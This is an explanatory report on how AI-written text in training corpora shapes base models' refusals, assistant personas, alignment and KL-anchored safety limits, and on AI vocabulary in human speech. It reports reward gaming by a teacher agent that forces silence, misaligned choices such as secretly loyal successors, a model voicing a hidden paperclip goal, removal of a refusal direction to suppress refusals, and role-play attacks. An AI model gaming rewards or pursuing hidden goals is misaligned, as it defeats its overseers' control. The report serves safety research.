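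The same applies to the filters that developers use to build training corpora. A filter that scores each document separately may keep all 100 versions of the assistant's story, because each one is well written. Removing duplicates may not help, because the same idea can appear in different words. A base model trained on that corpus would learn that people nearly always choose that idea.

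## What do base models pick up from AI text besides style?

Recent base models behave somewhat like assistants before any post-training. They often refuse harmful requests and have an internal representation of the kind of character that post-training turns into an assistant. AI text probably explains part of this, but models trained before ChatGPT also refuse, and much of the assistant's character seems to come from descriptions of helpful people. Text about AI systems has a clearer effect. It changes what a base model predicts an AI system will do.

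### Refusals before post-training

Traditional base models can refuse harmful requests even though nobody has trained them to. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, tested three base models with 100 harmful instructions. They presented each instruction as part of a dialogue, had the model write the reply, and counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were reacting to the harm in the requests.

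Two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, were trained after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and could have learned from its replies. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, learned from web pages collected before then. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, though it should hardly ever refuse if leaked ChatGPT replies were the whole explanation.

Its refusals were of a different kind, however. Qwen and Gemma often refused much as a chat model would, while LLaMA 1 gave short, blunt answers. The difference also appeared inside the networks. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Kissane and colleagues subtracted the average activations for harmless instructions from those for harmful ones, which gave them a "refusal direction". If r is this direction, scaled to length 1, they could remove it from any activation x by replacing x with

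x − (x · r) r

In the Qwen and Gemma base models, removing the direction almost eliminated refusals, as it does in chat models. Post-training therefore seems to strengthen a mechanism these base models already have. The same intervention failed in the LLaMA 1 base model, although it worked in Vicuna, a chat model built from LLaMA 1.

### Where the refusals come from

Readers of the post by Kissane and colleagues pointed out that the two newer models may not be base models in the traditional sense. The developers of Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, reported that its pretraining data included instruction examples and text that earlier Qwen models had generated. If Qwen 1.5 was trained on similar data, its developers deliberately taught it some assistant behaviour before post-training.

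Gemma 2's developers filtered its corpus to reduce unsafe text, which could increase refusals even if the corpus contained no AI text. Suppose a corpus contains 900 replies that comply with harmful requests and 100 that refuse. A filter that removes 90% of the compliant replies and none of the refusals leaves 90 compliant replies and 100 refusals, so the share of refusals rises from 10% to 53%. The reader who proposed this explanation later became less confident in it because it does not account for LLaMA 1.

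Human writing may be enough to explain LLaMA 1's refusals. Another reader observed that human assistants often refuse harmful instructions, and that a model would probably predict fewer refusals from a "henchman". A follow-up test used Pythia 12B, a base model whose corpus also predates ChatGPT. It refused 13% of the harmful requests in a bare dialogue, but all of them when the prompt described the speaker as a helpful and polite AI assistant. Many of these refusals were what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, where the reply is that the model doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out.

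A base model's refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that its corpus contains AI text. The chat-like wording and the shared internal mechanism are better evidence, but they come from a comparison of only three models, which also differ in size, ability and training data. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that LLaMA 1 may behave differently just because it is less capable.

Similar doubts apply to the name a base model gives itself. If it continues a dialogue by calling itself ChatGPT or Claude, it must have learned from text written after that name came into use. But that text could be a leaked transcript, a news article quoting one, or an example the developer deliberately added. The name may also be a sensible prediction, since many published dialogues with an AI assistant involve ChatGPT. It is therefore better evidence of when the corpus was written than of who wrote it.

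### An assistant modelled on helpful people

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for how a model's activations represent the assistant. They had three post-trained models answer the same questions in 275 roles, ranging from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. The main dimension along which the roles varied was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, near the models' default assistant, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical or dramatic characters were at the other. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activations minus the average for the other roles.

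To see whether this direction exists before post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. When these models continued openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", the speakers were more often therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals than without the added direction. The speakers also described themselves as friendlier and kinder, and mentioned religious or spiritual purposes less often. They conclude that the assistant mainly inherits its character from helpful humans in the corpus, and that post-training adds features such as being an AI.

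This is evidence against the idea that a base model learns its assistant character mainly from the output of earlier assistants. But the openings favoured human speakers, because people wrote nearly all the text that begins "My job is to". An opening from a chat transcript might have produced an AI speaker. Both base models also came out after ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show whether the direction would look different in a model trained without AI text.

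The axis also matters for safety. Models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The further a model was from the assistant end, the more often it answered harmful requests (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). Lu and colleagues limited how far activations could move towards the other end, which reduced harmful responses to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. So post-training ties a model only loosely to its assistant role, and the model can still take on the base model's other characters.

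### Characters that persist through post-training

Anthropic's post on *the persona selection model* offers a general explanation for these findings. In this account, a base model can simulate many characters, including people and real or fictional AI systems. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the finished system behaves.

In an example from the post, researchers asked Claude Opus 4, a finished assistant, how it differed from other assistants. They wrote the opening of its reasoning themselves, with a remark about hiding a secret goal. The model continued by saying the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Anthropic finds it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. The more likely source is text about AI in the pretraining corpus.

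The assistant also picks up human traits. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". The post suggests that if developers don't adjust emotional language in post-training, an assistant will probably copy the emotional expressions common in its corpus, especially those of earlier AI assistants. That would be a direct effect of AI text, but it is only a prediction. Anthropic is also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona selection model explains.

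*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this account on OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released copies saved throughout its training. In 17 of these copies, the researchers looked for directions in the activations for four traits: evil, sycophantic (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), impolite and humorous. They had each copy write about a character with the trait and one with the opposite trait, then took the difference in average activations. The first usable direction appeared after about 0.22% of the base model's training. The timing varied by trait, and the direction for humour barely worked even at the end.

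Directions from these early copies changed the behaviour of the finished assistant, even though their cosine similarity to the final directions was only about 0.3, where 1 means identical. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training adjusts how strongly a character trait appears rather than building the trait from nothing.

These traits don't necessarily come from AI text. People have written about evil and flattering characters for centuries, and the experiment did not separate human-written documents from AI-written ones. But the results suggest that if AI text changes how a base model represents a character, post-training may not fully undo the change.

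### Text about AI and text by AI

The paperclip example depends on what a text is about, while the AI shares in earlier sections depend on who wrote it. A novel with a murderous computer is human text about AI, whereas an AI-written page for a roofing firm is about something else. A chat transcript in which a model refuses a request and explains that it is an AI counts as both AI-written text and text about AI.

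AI-written text and human text about AI affect a human reference differently. AI-written roofing pages distort a base model's estimate of how people describe roofs. Human novels about AI influence what the model predicts when a prompt identifies the speaker as an AI, though they don't make the corpus less human. Filtering with a perfect detector of AI writing would remove the roofing pages but keep the novels.

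Text about AI can influence a model even if it contains no examples of the behaviour it describes. The post on *the persona selection model* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had never been trained on Pangolin's answers.

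### Changing only what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this effect in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents. The models differed only in the order of their training documents and in which text about AI those documents included.

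The researchers trained one model on the ordinary corpus. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI or described intelligent non-human beings negatively. Their blocklist flagged 9.3% of the web data, and they repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the corpus the same size. They trained two more models on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% extra documents, which showed AI systems either misbehaving or behaving well in high-stakes situations.

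The researchers measured misalignment with 4,174 questions about topics such as deception, seeking power and avoiding shutdown. Each question described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, an assistant designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. The extra documents described situations like those in the questions written from articles, and there were about 2,800 documents of each type for each of these questions. None were based on the textbook questions.

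| Base model | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it extended to the textbook questions. The documents about misbehaving AI had a small effect that did not extend to those questions. Tice and colleagues interpret the results as a self-fulfilling process, in which a model told to act as an AI behaves like the AI systems described in its training data.

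With two options, a model that chose at random would pick the misaligned one half of the time. So would a model that always picked the first option, because the researchers tested every question in both orders. The ordinary model's 45% is therefore only slightly better than chance, and may reflect confusion as much as an expectation that AI systems misbehave. The 9% figure is harder to dismiss, although the extra documents presented very similar choices thousands of times.

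These results don't isolate the effect of AI authorship. Six language models wrote the extra documents, which were also about AI. The researchers did not train a model on comparable documents written by people, and their blocklist selected text by topic, regardless of who wrote it. The experiment does show that the overall share of AI text in the training data is a poor guide to its influence. Documents making up about 1% of the data changed the answers by 36 percentage points because they all concerned the same kind of decision.

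### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, using 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. They tested the models with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. On the article questions, the model trained on the ordinary corpus chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose corpus had extra documents about well-behaved AI. Most of the difference between the two base models therefore remained after post-training.

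Post-training reversed the harmful effect. The model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI then chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on the ordinary corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to represent bad behaviour clearly may be easier to train away from it. But when they added these documents only late in the base model's training, the increase in misalignment persisted after post-training.

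Adding good examples late in training also worked well. The misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2% when the examples appeared only in the last 1% of base training, compared with 13.2% when they were spread throughout. Some developers of base models now include a small amount of instruction data near the end of training, and this data might therefore matter more than its share of the corpus suggests.

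These results may not generalise far. The models were small, and the researchers trained each version only once. The post-training was simpler than at leading companies, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse and toxic content, not deception or power-seeking. The tests covered what an AI should do in a single step, which may not predict how a capable system would act over a long task. Adding documents about well-behaved AI also reduced average scores on seven tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

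### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

So far, the training text has had some visible connection to what the model learned. In subliminal learning, a model passes on a trait through text that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) test when it occurs.

The experiment starts with two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student:

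1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves, say, wolves.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any reply that contains anything but numbers and separators.
4. The student trains on the remaining lists, without seeing the prompt about wolves.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student model sometimes names the teacher's favourite animal far more often than it did before training. If this happened in ordinary training, a base model could inherit the traits of earlier assistants from AI text on any subject, and a person reading the training data could not tell which documents were responsible.

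Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning depends on how the student trains. Most of their experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, a rank-8 correction has about 65,500 adjustable numbers, or 0.4% as many as the full table. The effect was usually strongest at a middle rank, and it disappeared when the student could adjust all of its parameters.

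The effect also depended on the system prompt, which identified the student as Qwen or ChatGPT, or was empty. The table shows how often a Qwen2.5-7B student mentioned wolves at rank 32 under each prompt, compared with a baseline of 8.9%.

| Prompt during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
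| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The rate was high only when the student had the same named identity in training and testing. Nief and colleagues traced most of the effect to the word "Qwen". When they switched on the learned correction only at that word in the prompt, they reproduced most of the preference, and when they switched it off only there, most of the preference disappeared.

Base models seem unlikely to acquire traits in this way, because their developers normally train all the parameters, and web text comes from many models and has no consistent system prompt. Even when conditions favoured the effect, Nief and colleagues saw it in Qwen and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. Their results do not rule it out for every kind of training, however. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and models from the GPT-4.1 family, which they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI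 does not disclose the service's training method.

Subliminal learning may be more relevant when a developer trains a model on the output of an earlier version of that model, since the two are closely related and often share a prompt. That would usually happen in post-training, or with synthetic text that the developer added deliberately.

### Base models as stand-ins for people

A base model could contain an assistant and still be a good model of people. In the largest test of this, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* found that base models predict people better than post-trained ones. The test used Psych-201, a dataset of about 25.9 million responses by 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychological experiments. Each record is a transcript of one person's session, including the instructions and everything the person saw. For each response, the researchers measured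 the probability a model gave to what the person actually did.

The average loss from post-training was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the loss grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The reduced variety of post-trained models' responses does not fully explain the loss, because these models were also worse at identifying the single most likely human response.

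Post-training can also make a model more human-like if that is its purpose. *Centaur* (2024) describes a language model trained further on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. On tasks outside its training data, it predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Developers who need a model of human behaviour might therefore get better results by training one on recorded behaviour than by using a base model.

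A model can predict people in general well without being a good model of a particular person. Giving models a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details hardly changed how well they predicted that participant, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. Proposals to imitate one trusted human would need something more specific than these details.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* found an improvement in newer base models, but this is weak evidence that AI text does no harm. The newer models may, for instance, have been trained on more published accounts of the experiments. None of these tests compares base models by the date of their training data.

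Psych-201 would be useful for such a comparison because it records what people did, but it would miss some of the changes. Its transcripts of psychological experiments strongly imply that a human participant is responding, so they would not show how the same model continues a request for help with a task. The model's corpus contains many AI assistants' replies to such requests.

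## How much does a mixed base model weaken a safety limit tied to it?

Mixing AI text into a base model's training data makes a safety limit tied to that model much weaker against any behaviour that is far more common in AI text than in human text. If AI text makes up 24% of the documents, a model can write entirely like the AI part while diverging from the base model by at most 1.43 nats per document. Cohen and colleagues allowed much more than that in an experiment, with limits of 10 and 20 nats. Removing the AI text would not fully restore the safety limit, because a model that stays close to an imitation of people can still behave very differently from people.

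### The cost of writing like an AI

Suppose that a base model has learned its corpus perfectly. Let H(x) be the probability of a document x in the human part of the corpus, A(x) its probability in the AI part, and α the AI share of documents. The base model then gives the document the probability

B(x) = (1 − α)H(x) + αA(x)

The first term is never negative, so B(x) is at least αA(x), and A(x)/B(x) is at most 1/α. For a model that writes exactly like the AI part, this gives

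KL(A || B) = Σ A(x) × ln(A(x) / B(x)) ≤ ln(1/α)

The limit is 1.43 nats at α = 24%, the estimated share for recent web pages with substantial text. At 2.4%, the share in the earlier example of a corpus made mostly from older crawls, it is 3.73 nats. Removing nine tenths of the AI text therefore raises the limit by only about 2.3 nats. These figures, like the later ones for mixtures, are derived from an idealised base model, not measured.

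The 1.43 nats is the total for a whole document, however long it is. Once the opening makes it clear that an AI system is writing, the base model predicts AI text from then on, so continuing in that style adds almost nothing. Over 1,000 tokens, the total averages about 0.0014 nats per token.

The same reasoning applies to a model that only resembles the AI part. Its divergence from the mixture is at most its divergence from the AI part plus ln(1/α). Because this added term is small, a mixed anchor permits nearly everything that an anchor made of AI text alone would.

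### A rare behaviour that becomes less rare

Suppose that some harmful behaviour appears in one in a million human documents and one in 1,000 AI documents (invented figures). With an AI share of 24%, its frequency in the mixture is

0.76 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.24 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁴

or about 240 times the human rate. If a behaviour has frequency p in the reference, the cheapest way to show it every time costs ln(1/p). That cost falls from 13.8 nats with a purely human reference to 8.3 nats with the mixture. The reward needed to make the behaviour appear in half of all documents falls in the same proportion, from 13.8β to 8.3β.

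A quantilizer's guarantee weakens more visibly because it depends on p rather than on its logarithm. With q = 0.01, the upper limit on the behaviour's frequency rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 42.

A small amount of AI text causes most of the weakening in the limit. In this example, a developer would need to keep the AI share below about 0.1% for the mixed rate to stay below twice the human rate.

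Such differences between human and AI text are plausible for habits that post-training creates. Lambert lists several that were common in early chat models, including stock phrases, evasive answers, flattery and excessive apology. A base model trained on many such replies will assign them higher probability, so a safety limit tied to it will penalise them less. For many other kinds of bad behaviour, such as insults, AI text is probably no worse than human text and may be better.

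If AI text is better behaved than human text, mixing it in strengthens the limit, but only slightly. Suppose that the behaviour appears in one in 1,000 human documents and one in a million AI documents. Mixing then raises the KL divergence needed to always show the behaviour from 6.9 to 7.2 nats and lowers the quantilizer's limit on its probability from 0.1 to 0.076. The effect is small because human documents still make up 76% of the corpus, so the mixed rate cannot fall below 76% of the human rate. Badly behaved AI text has a much larger effect, since it can make a rare behaviour hundreds of times more common.

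A real network may gain more than this, because it also generalises from what it reads. In Tice and colleagues' pretraining experiment, for example, documents about well-behaved AI had an effect far out of proportion to their 1% share of the data.

### Prompts and rewards change the mixture

The relevant AI share is the share among documents that fit the prompt. If a prompt is L times as likely to open an AI document as a human one, the odds that an AI system wrote the rest are

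L × α / (1 − α)

The table applies this to the harmful behaviour from the first example, which is more common in AI text than in human text. It assumes that the behaviour's frequency within each part of the corpus is the same for every prompt.

| Prompt | AI share given the prompt | Cost of always showing the behaviour | Quantilizer's limit at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 0% | 13.8 nats | 0.0001 |
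| 10 times as likely in human text | 3% | 10.4 nats | 0.0032 |
| Equally likely in both | 24% | 8.3 nats | 0.024 |
| 10 times as likely in AI text | 76% | 7.2 nats | 0.076 |

A single safety figure for a base model can therefore mislead. The limit may hold well for a diary entry but poorly for a polite answer to a technical question, the kind of text developers usually want from an assistant.

Rewards also shift the mixture. Hubinger and colleagues draw on a result by Korbak and others that training with a KL penalty approximates Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If every AI document gets a reward of 1 and every human document gets 0, the best policy at β = 0.5 writes like the AI part of the mixture 70% of the time, up from 24% in the base model. At β = 0.1, the figure is 99.99%. A developer who rewards a quality that is more common in AI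 text may therefore select for AI-like text unintentionally.

### Close to an imitator, far from the people

Even without AI text in the base model's training data, a KL penalty toward that model can fail to keep a policy close to human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues consider a base policy that imitates trusted people. Training this imitator keeps KL(people || imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy || imitator) small, but neither limits KL(policy || people).

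Suppose people never take a certain action but the imitator takes it 1% of the time. KL(people || imitator) is then only about 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people. A reward can also make the action much more frequent, since a policy that takes it every time need diverge from the imitator by only 4.6 nats.

Such errors are normal in base models. Hubinger and colleagues point out that pretraining penalises a model for giving human text a low probability, but barely penalises it for giving some probability to text that no human would write.

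Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result about new situations. Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian reasoner that considers every predictor a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts people's behaviour well.
2. Some variant of it makes the same predictions until a particular event happens for the first time, and predicts reward-seeking behaviour after that.
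3. If the variant's program is k bits longer, its weight is at least 2^(−k) times that of the original.
4. Both programs make identical predictions until the event happens, so observing people does not change their relative weight.
5. When the event does happen, a policy can switch to seeking reward at a cost of at most about k bits, or 0.69k nats.

The extra bits describe the reward, the event, a number related to the imitator's earlier predictions, and a search for a high-scoring policy. Cohen and colleagues call the search part small, but the total could still be large compared with the budget for one conversation. If k were 1,000, for instance, the total would be about 690 nats.

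But a policy incurs this divergence only once, however long it then acts. An agent limited to an average of 0.001 nats per token can diverge by a total of 1,000 nats over a million tokens. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit the total divergence rather than the average per token.

More human data helps surprisingly little. It makes unprecedented events harder to describe, because the simple ones have already happened, but the shortest description of an event that hasn't happened yet grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this with the experience of self-driving car developers, who still meet new road conditions after collecting enormous amounts of data.

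### A teacher who learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The Mixtral base model played the student and also served as the anchor. A second model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

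An ordinary KL penalty proved hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty stopped it from learning anything. The researchers instead built the agent so that its total divergence over a conversation could not exceed a fixed limit.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it at the start to establish a pattern of neither side saying anything. An empty reply scored a neutral 0.5, and exchanging empty replies let the agent collect many more rewards before the conversation ended. It also changed from double to single line spacing to fit more in. With 10 nats, the agent also moved towards silence but could not keep the student fully silent.

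In comparisons of paired conversations, GPT-3.5 chose the untrained base model over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to adopt any behaviour that the base model shows at least once in about 22,000 cases. Cohen and colleagues did not measure how often real teachers repeatedly ignore a student, but they doubt it happens even that often. The agent was therefore probably further from people than from the base model. The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested. The proof relies on high-reward policies being simple to describe, but silence is simple regardless of its reward.

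### What AI text adds

With a purely human record, the ideal imitator assigns some probability to reward-seeking only because it cannot rule that behaviour out. AI text can supply examples of it. If 24% of the relevant documents come from AI systems and one in 1,000 of those shows the behaviour, a policy can adopt it using at most 8.3 nats of the limit, however long a program would be needed to describe it. The policy also doesn't have to wait for a new event.

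AI text also undermines the remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose, a "pessimistic" imitator. This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action 5%, 1% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. When the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 100%, and the imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking a person for help. With high probability, the imitator is no more likely than the real demonstrator to take any given action, so a KL limit tied to the imitator is at least as strict as one tied to the demonstrator.

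But the guarantee protects only against errors in the imitation. If the demonstrator is a mixed corpus, the pessimistic imitator can still give a behaviour as much probability as it has in that corpus, including the probability that comes from AI text. To get a limit based on human behaviour, a developer would first need to know which documents humans wrote. Cohen and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows how to approximate their imitator efficiently enough to use. The imitator should need help less often over time, but people would have to remain available to give it.

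### Many small steps

Limiting the change in each round of training does not limit the total change if the reference model changes between rounds, as it does when developers use the latest reinforcement learning checkpoint as the next reference.

If the reward stays the same, each round multiplies each output's probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. After n rounds, the result is the same as one round with β divided by n.

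Suppose a behaviour starts with a probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1, all other behaviour earns 0, and β = 1.

| Round | Frequency of the behaviour | Divergence from previous round | Divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | under 0.001 nats | under 0.001 nats |
| 7 | 0.11% | under 0.001 nats | 0.007 nats |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.008 nats | 0.19 nats |
| 14 | 55% | 0.12 nats | 6.9 nats |
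| 20 | 99.8% | 0.001 nats | 13.8 nats |

No single step exceeds 0.12 nats, so a developer who compared each model only with its predecessor would see little change. If every round used the original reference instead, the frequency would stay at about 2.7 in a million.

The anchor can also shift as AI text from the web enters the training data of new base models. Suppose each new base model learns from a corpus of 76% human documents and 24% documents by the latest assistant, and post-training then uses this base model as its anchor. While the behaviour is rare, each generation multiplies the AI contribution by α × exp(reward/β), where α is the AI share of the corpus. With a reward of 1 and β = 1, that factor is 0.65, and the behaviour settles at about 2.2 in a million in the base model. With β = 0.5, the factor is 1.77, and the behaviour becomes more frequent for about 25 generations before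 levelling off near 12% in the base model and 50% in the assistant. This happens even though no assistant is ever more than half a nat from its own base model.

Human text limits this process but does not always stop it. The outcome depends on both the share of AI text and the strength of the reward. Keeping older corpora would slow the growth. The calculation also assumes that every assistant receives the same reward for the same behaviour, but developers change their rewards and may notice the problem long before the last generation.

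### Asking a predictor for human text

Prompting a base model for human work also becomes harder as AI text spreads. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a good predictor infers the most likely author from everything in the prompt. It is more likely to infer an AI author when the web contains more AI text, and when the prompt asks for work that people rarely produce.

The formula for prompts shows how strong the second effect can be. If AI systems are 1,000 times as likely as people to produce work that fits the request, an overall AI share of 24% rises to 99.7% for that request. The request may say that a human wrote the work, but the model's prediction also depends on how unlikely that is.

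Hubinger and colleagues give an early example in which GPT-3.5 wrote a short article about the future of AI and credited it at the end to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author at the start of the article instead, the model gave a person's name. This is weak evidence, since the model had already received some post-training that may have taught it to identify as an AI, and the researchers could not reproduce the output later.

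Their main concern is a predictor that imitates a powerful AI system with harmful aims. The corpus need not contain any text by such a system, because a model can extrapolate from descriptions of one, as people do. The predictor also need not be exceptionally capable, since even its best guess at a manipulative answer could do damage.

### Proposed remedies

Several proposals by Hubinger and colleagues try to make an AI author less likely by changing the world that the prompt describes. A prompt could include news that a disaster had destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or that a nuclear war had set back civilisation while some safety researchers survived. But the model may assign some probability to a powerful AI system already existing and having faked the news. If that probability is 1%, the model will treat news of any scenario with a probability well below 1% as probably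 fake. Describing a world in which developers build AI systems safely has the same weakness, and the person writing the prompt must also know which methods are safe.

The most direct way to reduce the problem is to ask the model for less. A developer could try increasingly difficult requests and stop when the answers no longer improve, because demanding more than the model can do makes it more likely to predict an AI author without improving the work. This limits the method to work that a person or group could plausibly do. Hubinger and colleagues expect that developers would eventually need other methods for work beyond that.

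They also consider splitting a hard task into many easier ones that the model predicts separately, so that each short piece is more believable as human work. Feeding one result into the next prompt would undo this benefit, because a year's research that appears overnight looks like the work of an AI system. Running many separate predictions also adds risk. If each has an independent 1% chance of imitating a harmful system, at least one such output is likely within about 100 runs.

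Another proposal is to train the model only on old text. It would then assign a lower probability to AI authors, but it would lack recent knowledge. Training on newer text and asking about the past avoids that loss, though contradictions may lead the model to respond as if the request were fiction. Labelling each document with its date and web address could help the model distinguish real sources from imitations, if the labels in the training data are accurate.

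Developers could also remove AI text from the corpus, hoping the model learns never to predict it. Hubinger and colleagues warn that any AI text left behind would contradict this lesson, and that nobody knows how to make a model learn it rather than something else. An AI system could also influence what people write.

They discuss two further options. One is to accept only answers that a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs, but this excludes most useful work, and the checker may have flaws. The other is to ask the model itself how to write a safe prompt. That question is easier than many others, but the developer still has to know whether the answer imitates a person or an AI system.

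All of this assumes the model behaves as a predictor of documents. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether it still does after reinforcement learning, and if it doesn't, careful wording offers less protection than their analysis suggests.

### How common KL penalties are in 2026

Most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still include a KL penalty, according to the September 2026 version of Lambert's textbook. Researchers also monitor the KL divergence during training, partly because a very large value can indicate a bug.

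Many developers have dropped the penalty when training models to reason through problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Lambert attributes this to longer training runs, rewards that are harder to exploit, and a wish to let the model explore. His examples include Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1, all from 2025. The list may be incomplete because developers don't always report every technique they use.

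A model trained without the penalty may still stay close to its starting point. Lambert describes research in which reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to the original model, because it learns from outputs that the model already produces. Hubinger and colleagues report a finding by Gao and others that an explicit penalty brought no more real improvement than stopping training early at the same divergence from the original model. Developers who rely on these effects have no fixed limit to cite in a safety argument.

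A mixed base model can matter even when no penalty refers to it. Reinforcement learning can reward a behaviour only if it appears during training. In the first example, 10,000 sampled documents would have a 1% chance of including the harmful behaviour at the human rate and a 91% chance at the mixed rate. Adding AI text to the base model's training data could therefore let reinforcement learning amplify a harmful behaviour that would probably never have appeared with human text alone. Instruction tuning normally comes between the base model and reinforcement learning, and it may make the behaviour rarer or more common.

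## Are people starting to write like AI without its help?

People have probably picked up some words from chatbots, at least in speech. In unscripted English podcasts, words that ChatGPT uses unusually often became more common after its release in November 2022, though some, including "delve", later fell below their expected frequency. Evidence about unassisted writing is scarce because researchers can seldom tell whether a writer had help.

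### Why researchers turned to podcasts

*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news writing from 2020–2021 with news writing from 2023–2024. Words typical of AI text became 15% more common on average, while matched ordinary words became 4.5% less common. But journalists may have used AI for some of the later articles, so the rise doesn't show that anyone's own vocabulary changed. Unscripted speech avoids this problem because speakers have to choose their words themselves.

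Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, and have since extended their data to April 2026. They kept 824,634 of 1.4 million English episodes, selecting those that appeared to be spontaneous conversation. Each episode had at least two speakers who took turns, and was classified as spontaneous by a model trained on people's ratings of how scripted a recording sounded. The model was about 90% accurate.

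To find out which words ChatGPT favours, the researchers had GPT models edit scientific abstracts from before its release, then compared the vocabulary before and after editing. "Delve" came out on top. They then estimated how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared:

1. They took words that the GPT models neither favoured nor avoided, leaving out the 20 closest in meaning to "delve", which ChatGPT might have displaced.
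2. From these, they chose the 100 words whose frequency had moved most like that of "delve" in the six years before the release.
3. They found the weighted average of these words that best tracked "delve" over those years.
4. They continued this average past the release and compared it with the actual frequency of "delve".

The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" differed from this estimate.

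| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample regardless of category | +9% | −35% |

The rise in science and technology podcasts is unlikely to be chance, since none of the 100 comparison words was as far from its own estimate. The rise in education podcasts is less certain, and there was a slight fall in sports podcasts.

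Other words followed a similar pattern. Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 gained ground after ChatGPT's release, 13 of them clearly, and only two clearly lost ground. Yakura and colleagues also checked whether the trends had begun earlier by pretending that ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates. Relative to their estimates, the favoured words' yearly growth changed by about 0.1% on average at the false dates and by about 8% around the real one.

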